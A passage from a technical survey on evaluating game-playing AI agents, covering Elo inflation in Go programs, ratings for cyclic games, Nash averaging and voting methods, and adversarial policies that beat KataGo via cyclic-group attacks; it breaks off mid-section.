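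According to the opening question in another forum thread, *How strong is leela zero actually?*, the listed rating later reached 15,000. One reply said Leela Zero was really about as strong as the AlphaGo version rated below 5,000.

### Where the error comes from

Some of Leela Zero's rating inflation came from luck, because the project promoted networks based on noisy match results and then used the same results to measure progress. Playing new games for the rating after each promotion decision removes this error.

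It wouldn't repair the chain of ten versions, which involved no luck. The cause there is probably specialization. A new version trains against a near-copy of itself, so it learns whatever beats that copy, including ways to exploit habits that other opponents don't share. This part of the gain may not help at all against the original. AlphaStar's latest-only agent went further and kept forgetting how to beat earlier versions.

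Ratings based on matches between versions also miss any weakness that all the versions share. In Go, many self-trained networks misjudge ladders, which are capturing sequences that zigzag across the board and depend on stones far away. Tian and colleagues tested ELF on 100 ladder positions throughout training, and it still made mistakes late in the run, even with four times the usual search. In *CGOS source on github*, a discussion started by Yamashita (2021), the programmer Rémi Coulom reported that his program Crazy Stone had twice beaten a strong Leela Zero network through nearly identical ladders, although Crazy Stone was searching only 15 times per move.

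Openings can cause the same problem. Wu wrote in Yamashita's thread that, for some pairs of programs, perhaps 30% of games went into one very sharp opening, the "flying dagger", where one side would have a blind spot and start the game at a disadvantage. A network that never plays this opening in self-play doesn't learn it, and matches against related networks don't test it.

Ratings also drift when the pool of players changes. In 2021 Coulom reconnected a version of Crazy Stone to CGOS, a server where Go programs play each other continuously. It used the same network and hardware as a version from three years earlier, but the old entry was rated 4,065 and the new one 3,618. Coulom suspected the cause was that mid-strength programs had left the server. These programs had easily beaten the weak program GNU Go and easily lost to the neural networks, which linked the bottom of the scale to the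 top. Without them, a strong newcomer's rating depended directly on its games against GNU Go and couldn't climb as high. Treating the two Crazy Stones as one player gave a rating of 3,778 but hardly changed the ratings of the other old programs, and Coulom concluded that there was no easy fix.

Hiroshi Yamashita, who maintains the server, had seen something similar among human shogi players. Ichiyo Shimizu, the strongest woman in his ratings, had 1,578 points counting all games and 1,286 excluding games against other women. Women mostly played each other, so few games connected them to the men.

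### Swings in strength

A smooth rating curve can also hide unsteady training. Tian and colleagues compared checkpoints from ELF's main run with three fixed opponents from an earlier project: one as strong as an advanced amateur, one as strong as a typical professional, and a "prototype" that had already beaten top professionals. The run improved against all three and matched the prototype after about a million training steps. But its win rates swung widely from one checkpoint to the next, even against the weaker opponents.

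Tian and colleagues expected smaller learning steps to reduce the swings, but they didn't. When the team continued training with even smaller steps, the network barely improved and became unstable. They suggest that the self-play games may have lacked variety by then because nearly identical networks were playing them.

Tian and colleagues also rated the checkpoints by Nash averaging, which scores each one against an equilibrium mixture of all of them. This showed a clear decline between 300,000 and 400,000 steps that the chained Elo curve did not show.

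Swings like these make it hard to judge the finished program's strength. Tian and colleagues used matches between checkpoints to choose their final network, which came from 1.29 million steps into training. They estimated that it was about 150 points stronger than the prototype, which would mean a 70% score. Yet they give the win rate at the end of training as 60%, or 70 points, and Facebook AI's announcement (2019) also gives 60% for the final model. The network may have weakened after 1.29 million steps, or picking the checkpoint with the best results may have favored a lucky one. Others can check, because Facebook released 1,500 intermediate networks from the run.

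### How KataGo rates its networks

KataGo's developers have tried to avoid most of these errors. In the 2019 paper, Wu took about every fifth network from a long stretch of Leela Zero's history, established their relative strengths, and rated KataGo's checkpoints by their games against these networks rather than by promotion matches. To choose opponents, Wu used the same x(1 − x) weighting as AlphaStar, with x as the predicted score. This favors even matches, which is useful because one-sided ones provide very little information about relative strength. The final ratings used about 21,000 games.

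KataGo's current public run began in 2020. Its 958 uploaded networks have played over 2.1 million rating games, which are separate from the training games and mix many different networks. Even so, KataGo's website carries a warning: "Ratings might still be mildly inflated due to only playing other KataGo nets".

Ratings from a mixed pool can stall or fall, which makes them more informative than a chain of promotions. In KataGo's records of an earlier run, the strongest network was rated 1687 after 117 days, then 1698, 1680 and 1690 over the next month. After the team reduced the size of the learning steps, the top rating climbed to 1919 in less than two weeks. The previous year's networks played in the same pool, so the two runs can be compared. The previous year's run needed 19 days to reach 908, while this one was at 959 after 15 and a half. According to the same records, two networks 400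 points apart may not score exactly the ten wins per loss that the Elo formula predicts.

KataGo's public ratings also give both players the same number of visits. This is easy to do on volunteers' very different computers, but it favors large, slow networks by giving them more computing time per move. According to an estimate on KataGo's site, doubling a network's speed adds roughly 150 to 250 points. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the search adds about 200. So a network that leads by 200 points at equal visits but takes twice as long per visit is probably no stronger on the same machine given equal time. This matters more when the network design changes, as in August 2026, when KataGo began to use transformer networks for self-play.

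A direct match can settle the question for two particular programs. Wu played KataGo against ELF in three matches of 400 games:

| Conditions | KataGo's wins | Lead in Elo, with two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal search, 1,600 playouts per move | 239 | 69 ± 36 |
| Equal time, 9 seconds per move | 246 | 81 ± 36 |
| Equal time, 7.5 seconds per move | 254 | 96 ± 37 |

KataGo was ahead in all three, so its advantage didn't depend on how Wu measured effort. The differences between the three leads are too small to mean anything.

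Fixed opponents also protect against drift, as the ELF matches did for Leela Zero, but once an agent wins 99% of its games against one, further progress hardly changes the score. A run therefore needs fixed opponents at several levels, preferably from several families, since a single opponent may share the agent's blind spot. For CGOS, Wu thought it most important to keep a variety of programs connected for a long time. Wu also proposed starting games from positions about 20 moves into professional games, with each pair of programs playing both sides. This would stop a few sharp openings from deciding so many results, though it wouldn't help with ladders.

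### What a table of checkpoints can establish

The most direct way to check whether an agent has forgotten something is to play it against all its old checkpoints. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, did this for simulated robots in four games: sumo, fencing, air hockey and boxing. Their agents played 60–80% of their training games against the latest checkpoint and the rest against older ones. After 70,000 updates, the final policy played 1,000 games against each of a series of checkpoints, the earliest from update 2,000. Rho and colleagues averaged the results over three training runs.

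The final policy won most of its games against early checkpoints. It won less often and drew more against later ones, but wins and draws together stayed above 50% against every checkpoint. In boxing it won over 80% of its games against every earlier version, so it was probably still improving when training stopped. Because it won by that margin against all earlier versions, not only the most recent, it is much less likely to have just found a trick that works against similar policies.

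For the other games, the 50% threshold is a weaker test than it seems. An agent that wins 10% of its games, draws 45% and loses 45% passes, although its score is only 32.5% when a draw counts as half a win. An exact copy of the agent passes automatically, because wins and losses balance and any draws push the total of wins and draws above 50%. Rho and colleagues plot wins and draws separately, which helps, but the score would be a better test. Averaging over three runs could also hide forgetting in one of them.

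Even a perfect result would cover only the last policy. With a checkpoint every 2,000 updates there are 35 checkpoints, and a full table of all 595 pairs would show whether versions from the middle of training beat each other in a circle. But every opponent would still come from the same run and would have been in the pool the agent trained against. Playing the three runs against each other would provide some outside opponents with little extra effort. Rho and colleagues brought in four people, who played five games of sumo each and won two of the 20. That is encouraging, but with so few games the true rate of human wins could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

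### Scaling laws on the Elo scale

Researchers have also used ratings among checkpoints to predict how strength grows with computation. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 checkpoints. On each board size, every checkpoint played every other 1,024 times. Jones then used MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, to set the rating of perfect play at 0. The best agents played about as well as MoHex.

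Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation raised the best rating by about 500 points. The pattern was regular enough that results on small boards predicted results on larger ones. Perfect play required about seven times as much computation with each step up in board size.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar lines for Connect Four and for Pentago, a five-in-a-row game with rotating quarters of the board. They point out that a straight line in Elo means a power law in playing strength. Give each player a strength γ, so that

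expected score of A against B = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B), and Elo rating = 400 × log₁₀ γ.

If the rating rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in some resource X, then γ is proportional to X^α, where α is that amount divided by 400. For two agents that differ only in their resources, the law predicts:

| Game and resource | α | Elo points per tenfold increase | Score with twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
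| Hex, training computation | 1.3 | 510 | 71% |
| Connect Four and Pentago, training computation | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Connect Four and Pentago, network size | 0.88 and 0.87 | 350 | 65% |

Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex is so much steeper. The cause may be the game, or that Jones varied the depth of the networks and they didn't. The row for network size applies to agents trained until more training no longer helps.

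All these predictions assume that odds multiply along the scale, as in the chain of ten versions. A straight line doesn't test this assumption. If inflation stretched every gap by a factor of 2.4, the points would still lie on a straight line, but α would be 2.4 times too large and the predicted scores would be wrong.

Both studies therefore checked their ratings another way. Jones rated every agent again using only its games against one top agent. The results were noisier, and the slope rose from 510 to 600. Inflation among relatives would have made the original slope steeper than the new one, so it probably didn't produce the law. This check is limited because weak agents almost never beat a top one. Under the Elo formula, an agent rated 2,000 points lower wins about one game in 100,000, and Jones could run only 64,000 games per agent.

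Neumann and Gros had the same problem when they rated their Connect Four agents against a perfect solver. Several agents never won a game, which gave them a rating of minus infinity. So they made a series of weaker opponents by adding different amounts of randomness to the solver's choice of moves. The ratings against these opponents gave almost the same α as the ratings among the agents, which is good evidence against inflation in Connect Four. Go has no perfect player from which to make such a series.

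*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the main practical use of these laws, choosing the best network size for a given training budget. This choice is less sensitive to the rating scale than the predicted scores are. Neumann and Gros find that the best size grows as computation to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.63, and stretching the scale by a constant factor would multiply both numbers equally, leaving their ratio unchanged. They calculate that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used networks up to 100 times too small for their training budgets, if the law for Connect Four and Pentago also holds for much larger games and a different type of network, which they leave open.

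## Ratings for games in which strategies beat each other in a cycle

Elo ratings can't describe rock-paper-scissors, because no set of numbers can put paper above rock, scissors above paper and rock above scissors.

Few real games are purely cyclic, because stronger players usually win. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) splits a table of results into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Ratings can describe only the transitive part.

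### Splitting a table of results

Take three invented agents. A beats B in 80% of their games, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in two-thirds. The split has three steps:

1. Turn each win rate p into a lead in Elo points, 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)). A win rate of 80% becomes a lead of about 240 points, and two-thirds becomes about 120.
2. Average each agent's leads, counting 0 against itself. The differences between these averages are the transitive part.
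3. Subtract those differences from the leads. The remainder is the cyclic part.

| | Lead over A | Lead over B | Lead over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +240 | −120 | +40 |
| B | −240 | 0 | +240 | 0 |
| C | +120 | −240 | 0 | −40 |

A's average is 40 points above B's, which leaves 200 points of A's lead over B unexplained. The averages also leave 200 points of B's lead over C unexplained. C leads A by 120 points although its average is 80 points lower, so the unexplained part is again 200 points. The cyclic part is therefore a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each of the three has a 200-point lead over the one it beats, equivalent to a 76% chance of winning.

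Ratings can reproduce a table exactly only if the leads around every group of three agents add up to zero. Here A's lead over B, B's over C and C's over A add up to 600.

Standard Elo ratings differ a little from these averages because the usual method chooses ratings that make each player's predicted total score equal their actual total. This gives A a rating of +31, B 0 and C −31. With these ratings, A's predicted score against C is 59%, but A wins only a third of their games.

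### Elo can be wrong without a cycle

If everyone plays everyone equally often, Elo ranks players by their total points, which can put the wrong player first. Suppose player A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. Over one game against each opponent, A averages 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 points and B averages 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40. Elo therefore ranks B above A and wrongly predicts that B will usually beat A.

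Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, analyze games of this kind and propose giving each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. The natural logarithm of the odds that i beats j is then

v_i × v_j × (u_i − u_j).

A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and reliably loses to stronger ones. Three players with strengths of 2, 1 and 0 and respective consistencies of about 0.08, 2.4 and 1.2 reproduce the example. The first player is the strongest but is very inconsistent, so all of that player's games are close.

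The choice of opponents can make Elo's errors worse. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three agents, in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. With one of each in the pool, fitted Elo ratings give A about a 78% chance against C. With ten copies of B, that drops to about 63%, because the ratings now depend mostly on games against B, and A and C do almost equally well in those games. As the number of copies grows, the prediction approaches 57%, the result of multiplying the odds from the two close match-ups. A training run that saves many similar checkpoints can create the same problem by accident.

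### How cyclic real games are

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, suggest that the games people like to play share a shape. If strategies are stacked by strength, and the width at each level shows how many of them beat each other in cycles, the stack is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, like a spinning top. The ends are narrow because there are few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone.

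"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that many games contain extremely long cycles. Suppose each strategy uses its opening moves to send the opponent a code number, while either side can still win. Both strategies then look up the two numbers in a shared table and play out the result it lists. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one huge cycle. In Go, each player can send about 1,000 bits by placing stones on half of the board, so Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows only 47 such strategies. These strategies often require a player to lose on purpose, and no sensible player would use them. The proof does not show that a training run will encounter these cycles.

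To test more ordinary strategies, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents for each of several small games, using tree searches with different depths and random seeds. Some of the agents tried to lose. For StarCraft II, they used agents from AlphaStar's training. They measured the width by Nash clustering, which computes an equilibrium mixture of all the agents, puts the agents in that mixture into the first cluster, and repeats the process with the rest. The three agents in the table above would form a single cluster.

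The clusters were largest at middling strength in all nine of the real games studied. In Blotto, a game often used in game theory, the clusters kept growing as strength increased. The evidence is limited by the choice of agents, since tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10^567 distinct strategies and a different sample might produce a different shape.

The shape matters for choosing training opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated training by starting with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replacing the oldest with the weakest available agent that beat the population on average. They chose the weakest so that luck wouldn't speed up progress. Small populations kept cycling without improving, but populations above a critical size reached the best strategies in nearly every game. If a population contains a complete cluster, an agent that beats every member must come from a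 stronger cluster.

Agents that use search or start by imitating people begin higher up the spinning top, where a smaller population should be enough. This may be another reason why AlphaZero could train against only its latest network. A designer can't calculate the critical population size for a large game in advance, because finding the game's widest level would require going through the whole game.

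In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human games. They collected over a billion records from two chess sites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month. They grouped players by rating, treated each group as one strategy, and counted the cycles of three. Cycles were most common and clusters were largest between ratings of 1300 and 1700. In a training simulation like Czarnecki and colleagues', populations of 50 or more converged.

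This is weaker evidence than the number of games suggests. A rating group mixes players with many different styles, so groups can form a cycle even if strategies don't. Sanjaya and colleagues used the result predicted by Elo when the sample had no games between two groups, and such predictions can't form a cycle by themselves. These gaps are probably most common at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, which could make the middle look more cyclic than it is. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles help explain why players get stuck between 1300 and 1700, but most players are in that range anyway. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar peak in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, again after grouping players by rating.

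Bertrand and colleagues compared individual players, using 4.7 million Lichess games between players rated at least 2400 and opponents rated at least 2200. For pairs with more than 80 games, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive. StarCraft II tournament results were less transitive, even for pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result fits the idea that chess has few cycles among top players, although the analysis covers only the main pattern and only pairs who play each other often.

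### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues' first alternative to Elo keeps the rating r and adds two numbers, x and y, for each agent. The predicted lead of agent i over agent j is

r_i − r_j + (x_i × y_j − y_i × x_j).

The term in brackets can describe a cycle. In the example with A, B and C, the ratings are +40, 0 and −40. If (x, y) is (15.2, 0) for A, (−7.6, 13.2) for B and (−7.6, −13.2) for C, the term gives A 200 points over B, B 200 over C, and C 200 over A. Adding the rating differences to these values reproduces the original table.

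They tried this on match results for seven versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen. Three of the programs formed a cycle:

| Match-up | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network vs AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network vs Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen vs AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

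Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three match-ups. Multidimensional Elo gets all three right, but its extra numbers make it easier to fit results already in the table. Bertrand and colleagues ran a harder test by hiding 20% of the match-ups in tables from many games and predicting them from the rest. Averaged over the games, their method predicted the hidden results better than multidimensional Elo while using fewer numbers.

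Multidimensional Elo also doesn't produce a simple ranking when the cyclic part is large, because the higher-rated agent may be more likely to lose. Lanctot and colleagues point out that copies of an agent still distort the ratings.

### Nash averaging and the effect of copies

Nash averaging, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, turns the table of leads into a meta-game. It computes a Nash equilibrium mixture of the agents, choosing the most evenly spread one if there are several. An agent's rating is its average lead against that mixture:

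rating of i = Σ p_j × (lead of i over j), summed over all agents j,

where p_j is agent j's share of the mixture.

For A, B and C, the mixture is 40% A, 20% B and 40% C. A's rating is 0.2 × 240 − 0.4 × 120 = 0, and the ratings of B and C are also 0. Nash averaging therefore rates the three equally, which is reasonable when each agent beats one of the others and loses to the other.

Now add an exact copy of C to the pool:

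| | Elo | Elo after copying C | Nash averaging | Nash averaging after copying C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +31 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | +53 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −31 | −23 for each copy | 0 | 0 |

B moves from second place to first in the Elo ratings without playing any better, because B now has two easy opponents. Nash averaging splits C's 40% share between C and its copy, so every agent faces the same mixture as before. Adding a copy of an agent therefore changes no existing rating, and the copy gets the same rating as the original. This property is called clone invariance. Without it, someone could raise an agent's rating by entering many copies of an opponent that it beats. A training method that keeps the highest-rated agents could also keep the wrong ones.

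A different weakness of Nash averaging is that a small change in one win rate can sharply change a third agent's rating. If C's win rate against A drops from 67% to 50.1%, all three agents still tie. If it drops to 49.9%, A beats everyone and the mixture becomes 100% A. B's rating then falls from 0 to −240, although none of B's results have changed. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump in this way. With noisy results, a few extra games between two agents could move a third from a tie for first place to last.

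The method can also ignore most of the data. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to Atari by having agents compete against a mixture of video games instead of against each other. When Lanctot and colleagues did this with eight agents and 54 games, the ratings depended on only four games. After they added the scores of a human and a random player, the ratings again depended on four games, but only Breakout was in both sets.

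### α-Rank and the cost of noisy results

α-Rank, which Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2019, also works with more than two players and with payoffs that don't add up to zero. Each player in the game starts with some agent. At every step, one player considers switching to a different agent while the others stay as they are. If the switch would change the player's payoff by Δ, the player makes it with probability

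(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−αmΔ)).

Here α controls how strongly the process favors improvements, and m comes from the method's evolutionary model. With α = 10 and m = 50, a player accepts a gain of 0.1 about 63% of the time and a loss of 0.1 almost never. α-Rank ranks combinations of agents by the long-run share of time the process spends on them. For A, B and C and a very large α, each agent is in use a third of the time.

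The ranking can depend on α. When α is very large, only the order of the payoffs matters, so a one-point difference in win rate counts as much as a fifty-point difference. α-Rank also isn't clone invariant in the sense above, because the shares must add up to 100%. If a copy gets as large a share as the original, some other share has to shrink.

A method that depends on the order of payoffs needs enough games to get that order right. In 2019, Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, calculated how many. With a very large α, the ranking is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of games for each combination of agents is more than

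8 × (M / Δ)² × log(2SK / δ).

M is the largest possible payoff, Δ is the smallest difference between two agents' payoffs against the same opponent, S is the number of combinations and K is the number of players. For two players choosing from ten agents, S is 100. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a 95% guarantee requires:

| Smallest difference in win rate | Games per combination |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | about 7,200 |
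| 1 percentage point | about 180,000 |

These figures are worst-case guarantees, and a real evaluation may need far fewer games. Rowland and colleagues also propose a procedure that needs fewer games. It keeps a confidence interval for every payoff and stops comparing two payoffs once their intervals no longer overlap, so most of the games go to close comparisons. No procedure is guaranteed to stop if two payoffs are exactly equal, as they are for exact copies of an agent.

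### Treating results as votes

Lanctot and colleagues take their alternative methods from voting theory. They treat each game or task as a voter that ranks the agents in it. The margin of one agent over another is the number of voters that rank the first higher minus the number that rank the second higher. Many voting methods put an agent first if it has a positive margin over every other agent.

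When agents beat each other in a cycle, none of them beats all the others, and voting methods differ in how they handle this. Suppose A, B and C play 15 games per pair. A beats B 12–3, B beats C 12–3 and C beats A 10–5, so the margins are 9, 9 and 5. Copeland's method counts the match-ups each agent wins, which gives a three-way tie. Maximal lotteries, the method that Lanctot and colleagues prefer, computes a Nash equilibrium from the margins, which here is a mixture of 39% A, 22% B and 39% C. To get a full ranking, they put the agents in this mixture on the top level, remove them and repeat the calculation for the rest.

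Voting methods can combine tasks with incompatible scores because they use only the order of the agents within each task, but this means a narrow win counts the same as a large one. If a deterministic voting method always picks the agent that beats all the others head to head, whenever there is one, it can't also guarantee that an agent that wins on two separate sets of tasks still wins when the sets are combined. Maximal lotteries avoid this conflict by returning probabilities instead of a fixed winner.

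Lanctot and colleagues tested the voting methods on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate and compete for territory. They ranked the players using most of the games, then checked how often the ranking disagreed with the finishing order in the other 3,000, and repeated this for 50 random splits. Copeland's method made the fewest errors. Approval voting, which here counted how often a player finished in the top two or three, also beat Elo, but the Borda count, another standard method, did worse.

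These results don't support maximal lotteries, because Lanctot and colleagues didn't test them on Diplomacy, where the table of margins for 52,958 players would have had about 2.8 billion entries. Copeland's method was the most accurate, but unlike maximal lotteries, it doesn't protect against copies.

### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. In other games, different Nash equilibria can give the same agent different ratings, and finding even one equilibrium can take far too long. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids these problems by using a kind of equilibrium in which the players can coordinate.

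Imagine a referee who draws one choice for each player, with the combinations following some distribution σ. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain on average by ignoring the referee and always making the same choice. The deviation rating of a choice is how much the player's average payoff would change by doing this:

rating of a′ = Σ σ(a) × [G(a′, the others' choices in a) − G(a)], summed over all combinations a.

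G is the player's payoff. The ratings are never positive, since a positive one would mean that a player could gain by ignoring the referee. Marris and colleagues select the distribution as follows:

1. Find a distribution that makes the highest rating as low as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the choices that must have this highest value.
3. Repeat for the remaining choices until all of them have ratings.

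The resulting ratings are unique and clone invariant for any number of players. In a two-player zero-sum game they match Nash averaging up to a constant, so A, B and C again tie at 0. They also jump in the same way if C's win rate against A falls below 50%.

Marris and colleagues applied the method to 2024 results from LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models. They treated the results as a three-player game, in which two players each choose a model and the third chooses a task that separates the two models. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tied for first because each did especially well on different tasks. Such a tie is fair if no model is best at everything, but it's less useful to someone who has to choose one model.

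They also tested whether the ratings help a population of game-playing policies improve. They started with eight random policies for each player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. Both deviation ratings and simple average payoffs brought the population closer to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings did so in a game that wasn't zero-sum. The setup is much simpler than reinforcement learning, where new agents come from training.

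### The limits of the pool

Suppose another agent, D, beats each of A, B and C in 60% of their games. Nash averaging would put D first. D might still lose every game to an opponent that uses an opening A, B and C never try, but the table contains no games against such an opponent. The other methods have the same limitation because they use the same results. Two agents with identical records against everyone in the pool get identical ratings, even if an outsider could easily beat one of them.

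Clone invariance makes it safe to add more agents, but only agents that play differently can expose a new weakness. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore expect Nash averaging to work best with a diverse pool. A hundred checkpoints from one self-play run may not be diverse enough.

### What people use in practice

Elo was still in common use in 2025 and 2026. KataGo's public run rates its networks on an Elo scale, and the developers of Ataraxos used Elo to compare versions of its search. Marris and colleagues say Chatbot Arena, a leading public leaderboard where people vote on language models' answers, also uses Elo ratings. They warn that someone could inflate a model's rating there by submitting many similar prompts that the model handles well.

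Researchers have made some use of the alternatives. Facebook's team used Nash averaging to check ELF's training in 2019, and policy-space response oracles often use equilibrium mixtures to choose training opponents. Lanctot and colleagues have published code for their voting methods in OpenSpiel, a free library of games and algorithms. It is unclear how many teams use these methods for routine rankings. Elo is easier to use, since a player's rating can change after every game without recalculating the whole table, and the difference between two ratings gives an expected score directly.

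## Training an opponent to find an agent's weaknesses

Ratings don't reflect a weakness that no opponent in the pool exploits. Researchers can look for such weaknesses by training an opponent, called an adversarial policy, only to beat one fixed agent. It may play badly against other agents.

In a small game, a computer can find the best response to an agent by working through every position, which gives the agent's exploitability exactly. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, too many to work through, so researchers train an attacker instead, which gives only a lower bound. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an attacker that wins 70% of its games against a Go program, playing both colours equally often, averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A best response would do at least as well, so the program's exploitability is at least 0.4. An attacker that wins only 30% averages −0.4, which gives no useful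 bound, because exploitability is never below 0. The program may be hard to exploit, or the attacker may have missed its weakness.

### Attackers in poker, robotics and football

Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced local best response for poker in 2016. It needs no training, only a copy of the program under attack, and it works as follows:

1. Assign a probability to every hand the program might hold.
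2. After each of the program's actions, check how likely the program would have been to act that way with each hand, and update the probabilities.
3. For each available option (folding, calling and a few sizes of bet), calculate the average winnings if neither player bets again. For a bet, include the chance that the program folds.
4. Choose the best option.

In the small poker game described earlier, suppose the bettor bluffs with one in five of its losing cards. After a bet, the chance of a bluff is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. Calling would then earn an average of 0.33 chips less than folding, so local best response folds.

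This short-sighted attacker won more than three big blinds per hand from leading no-limit hold'em programs (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). A player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75 big blinds per hand. The attacker lost to DeepStack when DeepStack's developers tested it. That is a good sign for DeepStack, but the attacker ignores all later betting, so it can't plan a trap that takes two rounds of betting.

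Approximate best response, which Finbarr Timbers and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a network much as AlphaZero does and needs no knowledge of poker. The difference from AlphaZero is that the attacker's search uses the fixed agent's own policy to choose that agent's moves. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the method won 90% of its Go games against a replica of AlphaZero playing without search, and 65% when the replica searched with 800 visits. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the replica's exploitability was therefore at least 0.8 without search and 0.3 with it.

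Also in 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to beat simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker won by falling over in odd positions, after which the runner fell over too, often without being touched. The runner did much better when it couldn't see the blocker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out that these robots played below human level, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill.

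Another approach is to search for situations that an agent handles badly, without training an opponent. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, did this for TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The method divides the pitch into 160 cells and assigns each situation to the cell where the ball is. It repeatedly makes small changes to a stored situation and measures how much better a reference policy would do from there than TiZero. For each cell and reference policy, it keeps the situation with the largest gap. The result is a map of TiZero's weaknesses, including situations that lead it into offside errors.

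### The attack on KataGo

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues chose KataGo because it was clearly skilled at Go. A stronger Go program would also beat KataGo, so a win alone doesn't reveal a specific weakness. They therefore looked for an adversary that took much less compute to train than KataGo and lost to players whom KataGo beats easily.

The adversary's network started out random and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. In its search, the adversary sampled KataGo's moves from KataGo's network. This assumes that KataGo plays without search, but running KataGo's full search at each of its simulated turns would have been far too slow.

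A random player almost never beats KataGo, so the adversary began training against early checkpoints. Once it won more than half its games against one checkpoint, it moved on to a stronger checkpoint. After it reached the strongest network, it faced increasingly long searches, up to 131,072 visits per move.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn, and the first adversary exploited this rule. KataGo passed while a few enemy stones remained in areas it had surrounded. Human players would normally treat those stones as dead, but under the computer rules KataGo used, they kept it from scoring the areas. The adversary then also passed and won. After 20 GPU-days of training, about 0.1% of KataGo's, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. But once the team stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

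The team then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version of KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the team estimates KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo's exploitability at that setting is therefore at least 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95 out of a possible 1. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which was 14% of KataGo's training computation by the team's estimate and 10% by a later one. An earlier version of the adversary, with about half as much training, won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo.

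The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On a public server, it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search modeled human opponents as KataGo, which may have hurt its play, but the team doubts that an accurate model of people would have made much difference.

### The error on the board

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. These empty points are the group's liberties. The adversary wins by capturing a "cyclic group", meaning a group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed ring. A Go expert on the team followed one game move by move, in which KataGo searched 1,600 positions per move:

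- Before move 10, KataGo put its own chance of winning at over 90%, because the adversary had opened badly.
- At move 20, the adversary started a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group was dead, and KataGo's stones went on to form a ring around it.
- From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside, which took more than 100 moves.
- At move 189, the adversary closed the trap. Until then KataGo could easily have saved the ring and won by a huge margin.

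In the ring attacks that Tseng and colleagues illustrate, KataGo can save its ring by capturing the small group inside before the ring runs out of liberties. A person who had played for a few months might have found a saving move. But KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and its estimate often drops sharply only one move before it loses the ring.

The expert examined ten of the adversary's losses. In every one, the adversary had built a ring or something close to one but failed to capture it. In four, it could have made the capture but let KataGo save the ring. In the other six, KataGo broke out, often with moves it would probably have played anyway.

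The expert learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help, winning over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. The trained adversary did much worse against other programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Human players have beaten both with the ring method, which suggests that the programs share the weakness even though the adversary's exact moves don't carry over well.

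### How much more search helps

Tony Wang's team tested the adversary against longer and longer searches by KataGo:

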